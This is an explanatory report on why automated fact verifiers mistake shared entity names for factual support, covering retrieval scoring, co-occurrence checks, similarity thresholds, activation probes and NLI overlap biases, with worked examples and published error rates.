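# Entity overlap mistaken for factual support in automated fact verification

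## What a fact verifier decides and where shared names mislead it

An automated fact verifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text supports a claim. Developers use verifiers to check machine-written summaries against the articles they condense, chatbot answers against the web pages they cite, and standalone statements against an encyclopedia. A recurring error in all these uses is that the verifier treats a claim as supported because it names the same people, companies or places as the source, even though the claim is wrong about how they are related.

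A dispute in Minnesota involves such a claim. Wolf River Electric (2025), a solar panel installer, sued Google over an AI-written search answer that its employees found in September 2024. According to the answer, the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. Google listed four sources. Two concerned a real lawsuit, which the Attorney General had announced in April 2022 against other solar firms and lenders, and neither mentions Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales and an Angie's List review, contain nothing about the Attorney General suing Wolf River. This description of the sources comes from Wolf River, but Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* also reports that the government had never sued the company, and that customers had cancelled contracts after reading on Google that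 it had.

The same answer later cited a customer-complaint page about Wolf River. Together, the cited pages mentioned the company, the Attorney General and a lawsuit over deceptive selling, but none showed that the company was involved in the lawsuit. The case isn't evidence about any particular verifier, but verifiers are meant to catch this kind of claim.

### Claims, evidence and labels

A verifier receives a claim and some evidence and returns a label. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, used three labels that much later work has kept: supported, refuted, and not enough information. Its annotators chose "supported" by looking only at the sentences they had selected as evidence and asking "do I have strong reason to believe the claim is true". A verifier likewise decides whether the evidence it receives gives good reason to believe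 the claim, so it should not label a true claim "supported" when that evidence gives no such reason.

The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" can be hard to draw. Suppose the claim is that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence calls her a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to answer "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. On that strict reading, a source seldom refutes a claim that merely gets a relation wrong. A report that one company sued another, for example, does not rule out a countersuit. So a verifier that looks for a contradiction will often find none, and it can then mistake a full set of matching names for agreement. Many evaluations merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into one label. Below, "unsupported" means any claim that does not qualify as "supported".

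Systems usually reach a label in four steps:

1. Retrieval: the system searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or the pages an answer cites, for documents that seem relevant to the claim.
2. Selection: it picks the few sentences in those documents that seem closest to the claim.
3. Judging: a model reads the claim beside the selected sentences and returns a label or a score.
4. Aggregation: if the model has judged several passages, or several parts of the claim, a rule combines the verdicts. The rule might pass a claim when any one passage supports it, or when each part of the claim finds support somewhere.

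The baseline system in *FEVER* had the first three steps. A verifier for summaries can skip retrieval, since it already has the article.

A verifier could wrongly accept the Wolf River claim because of errors at more than one of these steps. A search for the company and the Attorney General returns pages about either one, and selection keeps the sentences that name them. If the aggregation rule checks each part of the claim separately, it can then match "Wolf River has unhappy customers" to one page and "the Attorney General sued over deceptive sales" to another. Verifiers should still be allowed to combine pages, because some correct claims need evidence from more than one. Thorne and colleagues give the example that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the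 most populous. The county connects these two facts, whereas the Minnesota pages had only a subject in common.

### Entity overlap

It helps to write a claim in four slots: a subject, a relation, an object and any qualifiers, such as a date or place. An invented sentence will serve as the source in every worked example from here on:

> In March 2021 Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in Leeds over unpaid invoices, and in June 2022 Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull.

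The sentence contains two facts.

- Subject: Orrin Power. Relation: sued. Object: Tellwood Solar. Qualifiers: March 2021, in Leeds, over unpaid invoices.
- Subject: Tellwood Solar. Relation: closed. Object: its factory. Qualifiers: June 2022, in Hull.

An entity is a named thing: a person, organisation, place, work or date. Entity overlap is a fraction:

entity overlap = (entities in the claim that also appear in the evidence) ÷ (all entities in the claim)

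The claim "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power in Leeds in March 2021" has four entities, and all four appear in the source, so its entity overlap is 4/4, or 1. But the claim isn't supported by the source, where Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar.

The measure fails here because it compares two sets of names, which record neither the order of the names nor the verb. Swapping subject and object therefore leaves the score unchanged. With the verb "sued" fixed, there are two ways to order the companies, two possible dates and two possible cities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 claims. All eight have an entity overlap of 1, but the source supports exactly one of them. If other verbs are allowed, the number of unsupported claims has no obvious limit.

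### Four ways to keep the names and lose the support

In a wrong-relation claim, all the entities appear in the evidence, but the evidence does not support the relation the claim states. The table shows four variants. Its last column uses categories from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which classifies the factual errors that summarising programs make.

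| Variant | Claim about the source sentence | Entity overlap | FRANK category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | Orrin Power acquired Tellwood Solar in March 2021. | 3/3 | Predicate error |
| Swapped roles | Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power in March 2021. | 3/3 | Entity error |
| Wrong qualifier | Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in June 2022. | 3/3 | Circumstance error |
| False link | Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull because Orrin Power sued it. | 3/3 | Discourse-link error |

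The predicate is the word that expresses the relation, usually a verb. A role error can misplace just one entity, as when "Orrin Power closed its factory in Hull" puts one company in the other's role. The search answer that listed Wolf River among the defendants contained a similar error. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a more painful case, in which Microsoft's Copilot linked a retired journalist to crimes when his real connection to them was that he had reported on them.

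A wrong qualifier can involve date, place or scope, as in "Tellwood Solar closed all its factories in June 2022". The false link is perhaps the easiest error to overlook, since the source supports both halves of the claim but doesn't say that one caused the other.

Pagnoni and colleagues based their typology on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate with its participants and circumstances. Their examples use a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine is a predicate error, saying that it approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 is an entity error, and moving the Ebola approval to 2014 is a circumstance error. The text also mentions COVID-19 and 2014, so all three false statements have an entity overlap of 1, and an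 overlap check would miss them.

Two further categories are coreference errors and out-of-article errors. In a coreference error, a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing. "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar, and later it closed its factory in Hull" has this error if a reader takes "it" to be Orrin Power. Replacing "it" with "Orrin Power" would make this an ordinary role error. An out-of-article error is information that the source does not contain. FRANK's example is a statement that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the source does not mention China.

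FRANK's entity-error category includes both claims that name the wrong participant and claims that swap the roles of the right participants. A verifier could therefore get a high score on this category by noticing substituted names, even if it missed every role swap. Errors of scope, such as "all its factories", could reasonably count as either circumstance or entity errors, because FRANK's examples of circumstances include time, place and manner, while wrong attributes of a main participant count as entity errors.

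The wrong-predicate row has a similar problem, since the source mentions no acquisition and an annotator might call the claim an out-of-article error. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) merged several such schemes into four cells, based on whether an error distorts material in the source or adds material from outside it, and whether the fault lies in a noun phrase or in the predicate. The invented acquisition fits here as an addition in the predicate. But they dropped discourse errors, which were uncommon and absent from most of their datasets, so the false "because" has no cell. Role swaps don't have their own cell either.

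Human annotators also find these distinctions hard to make. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label each of 4,942 summary sentences and measured their agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual. Among sentences that all three called wrong, it was only 0.39 for the category of error. The categories are useful for describing errors, but small differences between category scores deserve little weight.

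### Invented names are an easier problem

"Orrin Power sued Kestrel Wind in March 2021" is also unsupported, but unlike the four variants, it includes a name that is not in the source, Kestrel Wind. Entity overlap drops to 2/3, and a program can flag the claim by looking up each name, without determining who sued whom.

Such a lookup would sometimes be useful. On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against AI-generated Google overviews that linked two publishing companies to other firms and to dubious business practices. The judges found no reference to the publishers in the source listed first. They also held that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the owners of those pages.

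Lookups can also fail, because a literal search for one name can miss a page that uses another name for the same business. One of the firms in the real Minnesota lawsuit traded as Brio Energy and as Pure Solar Energy, then changed its name to Bello and later to Avolta. A short name can also match more than one entity. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "David Beckham was with United", in which "United" might match Manchester United or United Airlines.

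The result also depends on which evidence is searched. A lookup would have flagged Wolf River as missing if it had searched only the Attorney General's announcement, but it would have found every name and flagged nothing if it had searched all the cited pages at once.

### The two error rates

A verifier can go wrong in two directions, and each needs its own rate:

- false acceptance rate = (unsupported claims that the verifier passes) ÷ (all unsupported claims)
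- false alarm rate = (supported claims that the verifier flags as unsupported) ÷ (all supported claims)

Of the eight "sued" claims, one is supported and seven are unsupported. A verifier that accepts every claim with full entity overlap has a false acceptance rate of 7/7, or 100%, and a false alarm rate of 0%. One that rejects every claim has the reverse, 0% and 100%. Neither verifier is useful, but either can look perfect if its developer publishes only the rate that is 0%.

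Most verifiers fall somewhere in between, depending partly on their threshold. Tang and colleagues treat a verifier as a function that scores each pair of document and summary, and they pass the summary if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce false acceptances and increase false alarms, but never the reverse. They compared methods on summaries from two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. For every method with a threshold, the best threshold was on average higher on CNN/Daily Mail, so a developer who uses one threshold for both collections risks poor results on at least one.

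The term "false positive" can refer to opposite mistakes in this literature. It means a false acceptance if "positive" means that the source supports the claim, and a false alarm if "positive" means that the verifier has detected an error. Both readings can arise in the same paper. Tang and colleagues call the tools "error detectors" in their subtitle but code a consistent summary as 1. From here on, this report labels every error figure as a false acceptance rate or a false alarm rate, whatever its source called it.

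Some published figures resist that conversion. Balanced accuracy, a common one, is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it stops:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false alarm rate) ÷ 2

A verifier that accepts every summary scores 50%. Tang and colleagues' best result with a single threshold on CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the newest models in their test was 70.2%, from QuestEval, which checks a summary by generating and answering questions. At that score, the two error rates add up to 59.6 percentage points. The verifier could be passing one in ten unsupported summaries and flagging about half of the supported ones, or passing about half of the unsupported summaries and flagging one in ten supported ones.

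## Retrieval, co-occurrence and similarity scores

A verifier that has to find its own evidence starts with a search, which ranks texts by the words they share with the claim or by how close they are to it in topic. Neither measure depends much on who did what to whom. This is mostly harmless for finding evidence, because the judging model needs the report of a lawsuit to reject a false claim about it. It becomes a problem when texts that only repeat the names push the report out of the results, or when a developer uses the matching score as the verdict.

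### Matching words: BM25

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words. It gives each word of the claim a weight for rarity, adjusts the weight for how often the word occurs in the passage, and adds up the results:

score = sum over the claim's words of IDF × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

In the first line, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length in the collection. Developers choose k, which limits how much repetition can add to the score, and b, which controls the penalty for long passages. They often set k to 1.2 and b to 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is the rarity weight, where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

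BM25 scoring does not take word order into account. "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar" and "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" contain the same five words, so every passage gets the same score for both claims, and a search for either returns the same ranking.

The verb also has much less weight than the names. Suppose a collection has a million passages, "Orrin" and "Tellwood" each occur in 20, and "sued" occurs in 20,000. Each name then has a rarity weight of 10.8, and the verb has a weight of 3.9. The table shows the scores of three passages of average length on those three words, with k set to 1.2.

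| Passage | "Orrin" | "Tellwood" | "sued" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source sentence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 29.6 |
| A trade directory that lists both companies | 3 | 3 | 0 | 33.9 |
| A report that another firm sued Tellwood Solar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14.7 |

The directory ranks first, although it contains nothing about a lawsuit. If the verifier keeps only the top five passages and the collection holds five such directories, the judging model never receives the source. A passage saying that Orrin Power "took Tellwood Solar to court" would get no credit for the verb.

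Developers still use BM25, and it can outperform neural retrievers. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two of them in a question-answering system. The system gave exactly the right answer to 32.7% of questions with BM25, the best of the three, and to 27.5% with the worst.

### Matching vectors: dense retrieval

A dense retriever uses a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the claim's. The usual score is the cosine:

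cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors position by position, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. Some retrievers skip the division and use the sum as the score.

The simplest encoder would average one fixed vector per word, giving a claim and its role-swapped version a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Current encoders respond to word order, so the two claims get different vectors, but these can still be closer together than the vectors for two paraphrases of the same fact.

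*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its program parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, swaps two nodes, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". In 20.84% of cases across 29 embedding models (encoders that produce such vectors), the role-swapped sentence scored at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase did. When a word was replaced with its opposite instead, the figure was 30.96%.

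Some of that effect comes from vocabulary, because a role swap keeps nearly every word while a paraphrase may replace most of them. Li and colleagues tested models with two sets of paraphrases. When the paraphrases reused most of the original's words, many models scored above 0.9 on a combined accuracy measure covering all the edit types. The best model reached only 0.80 on the other set, where the wording varied much more.

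*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) makes the same objection to tests of negation. Its reversed statements shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the originals, while its faithful rewrites shared about 6%. Compared that way, the reversal appeared to move the vector less than the rewrite in all 180 cases, but in a factorial comparison it moved the vector more in 29 of 36. The paper covers negation and similar edits but not role swaps. A fair test of role swaps would compare "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" with "Tellwood Solar was sued by Orrin Power", which differ by two short words, and check which is closer to the source.

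Embeddings carry some information about relations, but an expected entity can outweigh it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight dense retrievers a question and two candidate sentences. For a question about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, the candidates were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which has the right relation but an unexpected country, and "Mukul Roy died in India", which has the expected country but the wrong relation. A retriever that ranked by relation would always put the first kind of sentence on top, but these retrievers ranked the second kind higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the larger of the two Qwen models, had the highest rate.

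Avigad and colleagues measured these rates only on examples in which the underlying language model already gave the expected answer a higher probability, and they wrote all the sentences from templates. The rate also varied widely by relation. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it was 0% for diplomatic relations, 41.1% for place of birth and 99.2% for manufacturer, where the competing sentence might say that the expected company owned the product. The queries were questions that left out the answer, whereas a claim sent to a verifier already contains all its names, so a passage can match them directly without relying on what the encoder learned in training.

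Repeating a name can raise a dense retrieval score much as it raises a BM25 score. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes this as repetition bias, where the retriever ranks a document above another with equivalent facts if it mentions the key entities more often. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) created artificial documents that triggered several such biases at once but lacked the answer. Retrievers chose the document containing the answer over these in fewer than 10% of cases.

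### A false name can lead the search astray

False claims are especially prone to this because they often include a name unrelated to the evidence against them. In *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*, Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021) looked for such names in the FEVER dataset by linking the names in each claim to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and checking whether it recorded a relation between any two of them. Among claims with several entities, they found a relation in 998 of 2,402 supported claims (41.5%) and 571 of 2,499 refuted ones (22.8%).

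A verifier could use that gap by accepting every claim whose entities Wikidata links. On these claims, its false acceptance rate would be 22.8% and its false alarm rate 58.5%, for a balanced accuracy of only 59.3%. The linked relation can also differ from the one claimed. For example, if Wikidata records that a person died in a city, the verifier would accept the claim that she was born there.

The study focused mainly on the search. One FEVER claim is that Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows. A sentence on his Wikipedia page refutes this by naming his roles in an ABC sitcom and a CBS sitcom. Dong and colleagues' basic selection model, a neural network that scores each sentence for relevance, returned five sentences, none containing Galecki's name. Three came from pages about *The Tonight Show*, an NBC programme, including one about the years when Johnny Carson, who shares Galecki's first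 name, hosted it.

To test the effect, they took true claims and replaced the second entity with another of the same kind from Wikidata, so that the original evidence should refute the new claim. They measured recall, roughly the share of claims for which a model's top five sentences included the needed evidence. With the correct documents already in the pool, the basic model's recall was 91.9% on the original claims and 68.8% on 1,102 altered ones. Training on similar altered claims raised recall on the altered set to 81.3%. Training one model to find supporting sentences and another to find refuting ones, then merging their results, raised it from 68.8% to 76.7%.

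The gain from training on altered claims nearly disappeared on FEVER's hidden test set, where recall rose from 86.8% to 87.2%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the earlier document search had already missed some of the evidence. In a sample of 100 of their altered claims, five were still true and 22 were too odd to judge. Each alteration also introduces a new name, so these aren't strictly wrong-relation claims.

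A judging model can still avoid accepting a false claim when retrieval misses the evidence against it. If it receives five sentences about NBC, it should answer "not enough information". But those sentences match the claim's topic and half its names, and the sentence that would contradict the claim is missing. Only a test that separates retrieval errors from judgement errors, like one described later, can show which step failed.

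### Treating co-occurrence as evidence

Two entities co-occur when both names appear in the same stretch of text. The idea that co-occurrence is evidence about how the entities are related is older than language-model verifiers. It comes from relation extraction, the task of turning text into database entries such as "Edwin Hubble, place of birth, Marshfield".

Training a program for this task used to require sentences labelled by hand. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) instead used Freebase, a large database of facts. For each pair of entities that Freebase listed under a relation, they collected the Wikipedia sentences that named both and used them as training examples of that relation. This method, called distant supervision, produced 10,000 database entries for 102 relations with a precision of 67.6%, so about a third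 of the entries were wrong.

Mintz and colleagues wrote only that a sentence containing two entities from a known relation "might express that relation", and they pooled evidence from many sentences because any single one could mislead. For example, Freebase records that France contains Nantes, but a sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France is poor evidence for that fact.

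Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, stated the assumption more strongly, as a rule that every sentence naming two related entities expresses their relation. They measured how often this fails by reading 100 sentences for each of three relations in each of two collections. The table gives the share of sentences that named both entities without expressing the relation.

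| Relation in Freebase | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| One place contains another | 20% | 10% |

The average is 31% for the newspaper and 17% for Wikipedia in the table, although the paper's text gives about 13% for Wikipedia. Riedel and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts' purposes. A news story names a person and a country because something happened there, and it seldom mentions the person's citizenship, whereas an encyclopedia article on the same person probably would.

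The 31% figure understates the problem for verification. According to Freebase, every pair in the sample stood in the relation, so the figure is an error rate for true facts only. When a claim gives the wrong relation between two entities, no accurate sentence naming both will express it. A verifier that counts such sentences as support will accept the false claim whenever it finds one.

To fix this, Riedel and colleagues assumed only that at least one of the sentences might express the relation, and had the model infer which ones did. Precision among the 1,000 most confident predictions rose from 87% to 91%.

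### QuCo-RAG's co-occurrence check

Min and colleagues revived co-occurrence as a warning signal in QuCo-RAG, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. QuCo-RAG fetches more documents when it detects a likely hallucination, a statement the model has made up.

After the model writes a sentence, a small program extracts its facts as triplets of head entity, relation and tail entity. For each triplet the system then searches the text that the model was trained on:

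cooc(h, t) = number of text windows in the training corpus that contain both h and t

The corpus has about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a window is 1,000 tokens long. If any triplet in the sentence has a count of zero, the system fetches documents and rewrites the sentence.

In one example, a model was asked who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. It correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski, but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together in the corpus, which triggered a search that led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. The check suits errors like this one, in which the model links a person to the wrong name.

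Min and colleagues left the relation, r, out of the formula because writers express a relation in many ways ("employed by", "worked at") and vary names much less. They acknowledge that a positive count therefore doesn't show that the stated relation is right, although a count of zero is a strong warning. In the running example, a corpus that contains the source sentence has at least one window with both companies, so "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" passes. The Wolf River claim would also pass if the corpus included news reports about the company's dispute with Google, since these name the company together with the Attorney General.

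Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2-Thinking to mark the hallucinated sentences in those answers, then counted how many of those sentences the check had flagged.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
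| Flagged by the co-occurrence check | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
| Missed | 88 (48.1%) | 107 (53.0%) |
| Misses due to a wrong relation | 60 (68.2% of misses) | 63 (58.9% of misses) |
| Flagged after adding a relation check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |
| Retrievals per question, without and with the relation check | 2.70 and 3.74 | 2.43 and 3.68 |

The false acceptance rate for hallucinated sentences was 48.1% on one set and 53.0% on the other. Wrong relations between entities that co-occur made up most of the misses and nearly a third of all the hallucinated sentences.

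With the added check, when two entities co-occur, the system also searches the corpus for the head, relation and tail as one continuous phrase, and it fetches documents if the phrase never appears. This would catch "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power". Detection rose by about 30 percentage points on both datasets, but retrievals rose by 39% on HotpotQA and 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The share of exactly right answers rose by 2.4 and 2.1 points, respectively.

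The detection test included only wrong answers, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. This is a serious gap for the phrase search, which would flag the true claim "Orrin Power took legal action against Tellwood Solar" if every page in the corpus said "sued". Alternative names, such as "NYC" for "New York City", can also cause false alarms. In QuCo-RAG a false alarm leads to just one extra search, so Min and colleagues can use a strict test. A verifier that rejected claims on the same signal would reject some true ones, and these figures can't be used to estimate how many.

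### Using similarity as the verdict

Some systems go further and use a similarity score to judge whether an answer is faithful to its source. This requires a threshold, and *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tests how well such scores work when the threshold is set to catch nearly all hallucinations.

His simplest score compares the answer's vector with the vector of each retrieved document and keeps the best match:

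score = 1 − (highest cosine between the answer and any document)

A high score means that the answer is far from everything in the evidence. He also built a combined score that averages this one with two others. One comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is the share of the answer's words that have no close match in the documents.

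To set the threshold he used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a target error rate into a cut-off. It works in three steps:

1. Collect answers known to be hallucinated, and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and choose the share of hallucinations that the detector may miss, such as 5%.
3. Set the threshold at the score 5% of the way up the list, and flag every new answer that scores at least that much.

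With 599 known hallucinations, the threshold would be the 30th lowest score. About 95% of new hallucinations should then score high enough to be flagged, provided they resemble the known ones. The method does not limit how many faithful answers the detector flags, so if their scores are similar, it will flag them as well.

This happened on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones written by ChatGPT. The hallucinated answers had an average combined score of 0.332, and the faithful ones 0.302. The threshold had to drop to 0.060, where the detector caught 94.5% of the hallucinations but also flagged every faithful answer. Neither the cosine score alone nor a larger embedding model from OpenAI did better. When the detector was allowed to miss about a fifth of the hallucinations, it still flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers.

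Sinha then gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, prompting it to judge whether the response was faithful to the document. It caught 67% of the hallucinations with a 7% false alarm rate. The two methods' false alarm rates aren't directly comparable, because the embedding detector caught about 95% of the hallucinations. When Sinha lowered the embedding detector's detection rate to 67%, he estimated that its false alarm rate would still be about 78%.

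It is harder to say how far this carries over to wrong-relation claims, because Sinha never separates relation errors from others. He read 30 hallucinated HaluEval answers and put 87% of them down to subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, a group that includes both claims attributed to the wrong person and overgeneralisations. He worked alone and with small samples. He tested the judge on 200 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. An appendix gives the rate as 11%, and the paper often refers to the judge as GPT-4. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers from several language models whose labels researchers have since re-annotated, the detector's false alarm rate was 87.7%, but the test included only 65 faithful answers.

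His control test was also easy. He made artificial hallucinations by pairing each document with the answer to a different question, and the detector caught 95.8% of them with no false alarms. An answer to a different question usually contains different names, so the result shows that cosine similarity can detect a change of subject, but not how the detector would handle an answer with the right names in the wrong roles.

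Sinha's results do not establish his conclusion that the information the task requires cannot be obtained from embeddings. A combination of two NLI models, also in his comparison, detected 93.2% of the HaluEval hallucinations with a 57% false alarm rate. That rate is still poor, but it is well below 100%, and these models process the document and the answer together instead of comparing two finished vectors. It is safer to conclude that a cosine threshold should not be used to decide whether an answer is faithful, though it can still be useful for finding passages for a better judge to read.

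### Probes that check one name at a time

Another kind of detector uses the language model's internal activations instead of documents. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read these activations as the model generates text and estimate for each token the probability that it belongs to a made-up entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

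The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each name, date or citation in a text and marked it as supported or not. In a check with planted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The probes run as the model generates text and add almost no computation. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the better of two probe designs detected 72% of hallucinated entities in long answers at a 10% false alarm rate, which is a false acceptance rate of 28% per entity. The best method based on the model's own uncertainty detected 39% at the same false alarm rate.

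Checking entities one by one can miss false claims about how they are related. Obeso and colleagues call this the core limitation of their approach, because many factual errors are "relational rather than atomic". In "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power in March 2021", both companies and the date are real, so a labeller checking each entity would find nothing to mark as invented, even if there was no lawsuit. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase instead, such as an invented detail about where something happened. This adds some relational errors to the training data, but it also makes it less clear what the probe is learning to detect.

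The probes may detect more than their labels cover. They also worked on mathematics problems, which have no names to invent, and Obeso and colleagues think the probes could be responding to a broader signal that the model is wrong. Nobody has yet reported the probes' detection rate on wrong-relation claims alone. Measuring it would require answers in which every entity is real and only the relation is false.

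## What inference datasets teach models about shared words

A natural language inference (NLI) model processes the evidence and the claim together, so it could in principle detect that two names have switched places. Whether it does so depends largely on its training examples. In the best-known training set, a sentence that uses only words from another sentence usually follows from it.

### How an NLI model learns

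An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means a reader who accepts the premise would take the hypothesis to be true. "Contradiction" means the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" covers everything else. Most of the work below uses MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a 2018 dataset with 392,702 training pairs. Its premises come from many kinds of speech and writing, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label. For "You outwitted me", the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" is a contradiction.

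Training usually starts from a model that already has some knowledge of language, such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Adapting it to the new task is called fine-tuning, and each round has four steps:

1. The program joins the premise and hypothesis into one text, and BERT turns this into a vector.
2. A small classifier converts the vector into three probabilities, one per label.
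3. The program computes the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label.
4. It adjusts the weights of BERT and the classifier slightly to reduce the loss.

To use an NLI model as a verifier, a developer supplies the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Entailment then means "supported", contradiction means "refuted" and neutral means "not enough information". This is convenient because the developer doesn't need to collect labelled claims. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a ready-made NLI model this way in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* to look for contradictions between the steps of a chatbot's reasoning. Sinha's comparison of hallucination detectors included two such models.

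### Why overlap is an attractive rule

Fine-tuning rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that has little to do with meaning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) identified three such patterns and counted how many MNLI training pairs fit or break each one. The first row includes every pair in the second, and the second includes every pair in the third.

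| Rule | Assumes that a premise entails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break it | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the full-overlap pairs in a slightly smaller copy of the training set and found 2,139 labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. This imbalance gives a model a strong incentive to associate full overlap with entailment. A model that gave each label a probability of one third would have an average loss of 1.10 on these pairs. Matching the probabilities to the labels' observed shares would lower that to 0.39. Learning the exceptions as well could reduce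 the loss by at most another 0.39 per pair, but these pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the average loss over the whole set would fall by at most about 0.002.

In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis leaves out, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these pairs correctly by learning that a dropped "not" signals contradiction, without learning to tell who did what to whom. Role swaps, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", are rare.

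A weaker form of the rule applies to far more of the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked whether the number of words the two sentences shared was more than half the number in the shorter one. In their sample, 39% of entailment pairs met this condition, and 54% of the pairs that met it were entailments, compared with a third of all pairs. To test whether models rely on this cue, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite pairs to remove the overlap without changing the correct label. The predicted probability of entailment fell by 13 percentage points on average. The effect appeared in both BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same basic design but more pretraining. The drop is an upper estimate of the effect of overlap because the rewrites often removed other cues too.

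The weaker cue matters more for claims about named entities. Four of the five words in "Orrin Power acquired Tellwood Solar" are in the source sentence, so the claim passes the test easily even though the source mentions no acquisition.

The pattern probably arises because people asked to write a hypothesis that follows from a premise can do so quickly by reusing its words. McCoy and colleagues expect any dataset collected this way to have the same bias. Having a language model write the pairs doesn't remove it. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and used it to generate 1.8 million new pairs. Full overlap was more than twice as common as in MNLI, and 92% of the overlapping pairs were labeled entailment.

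### HANS: sentences where the rules fail

A model that had learned these rules would still do well on new MNLI pairs, because the rules work there too. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. These are examples of the wrong half:

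- Lexical overlap: "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains the words "the lawyer danced", but it was the senator who danced.
- Constituent: "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" contains the clause "the actor slept" without asserting it.

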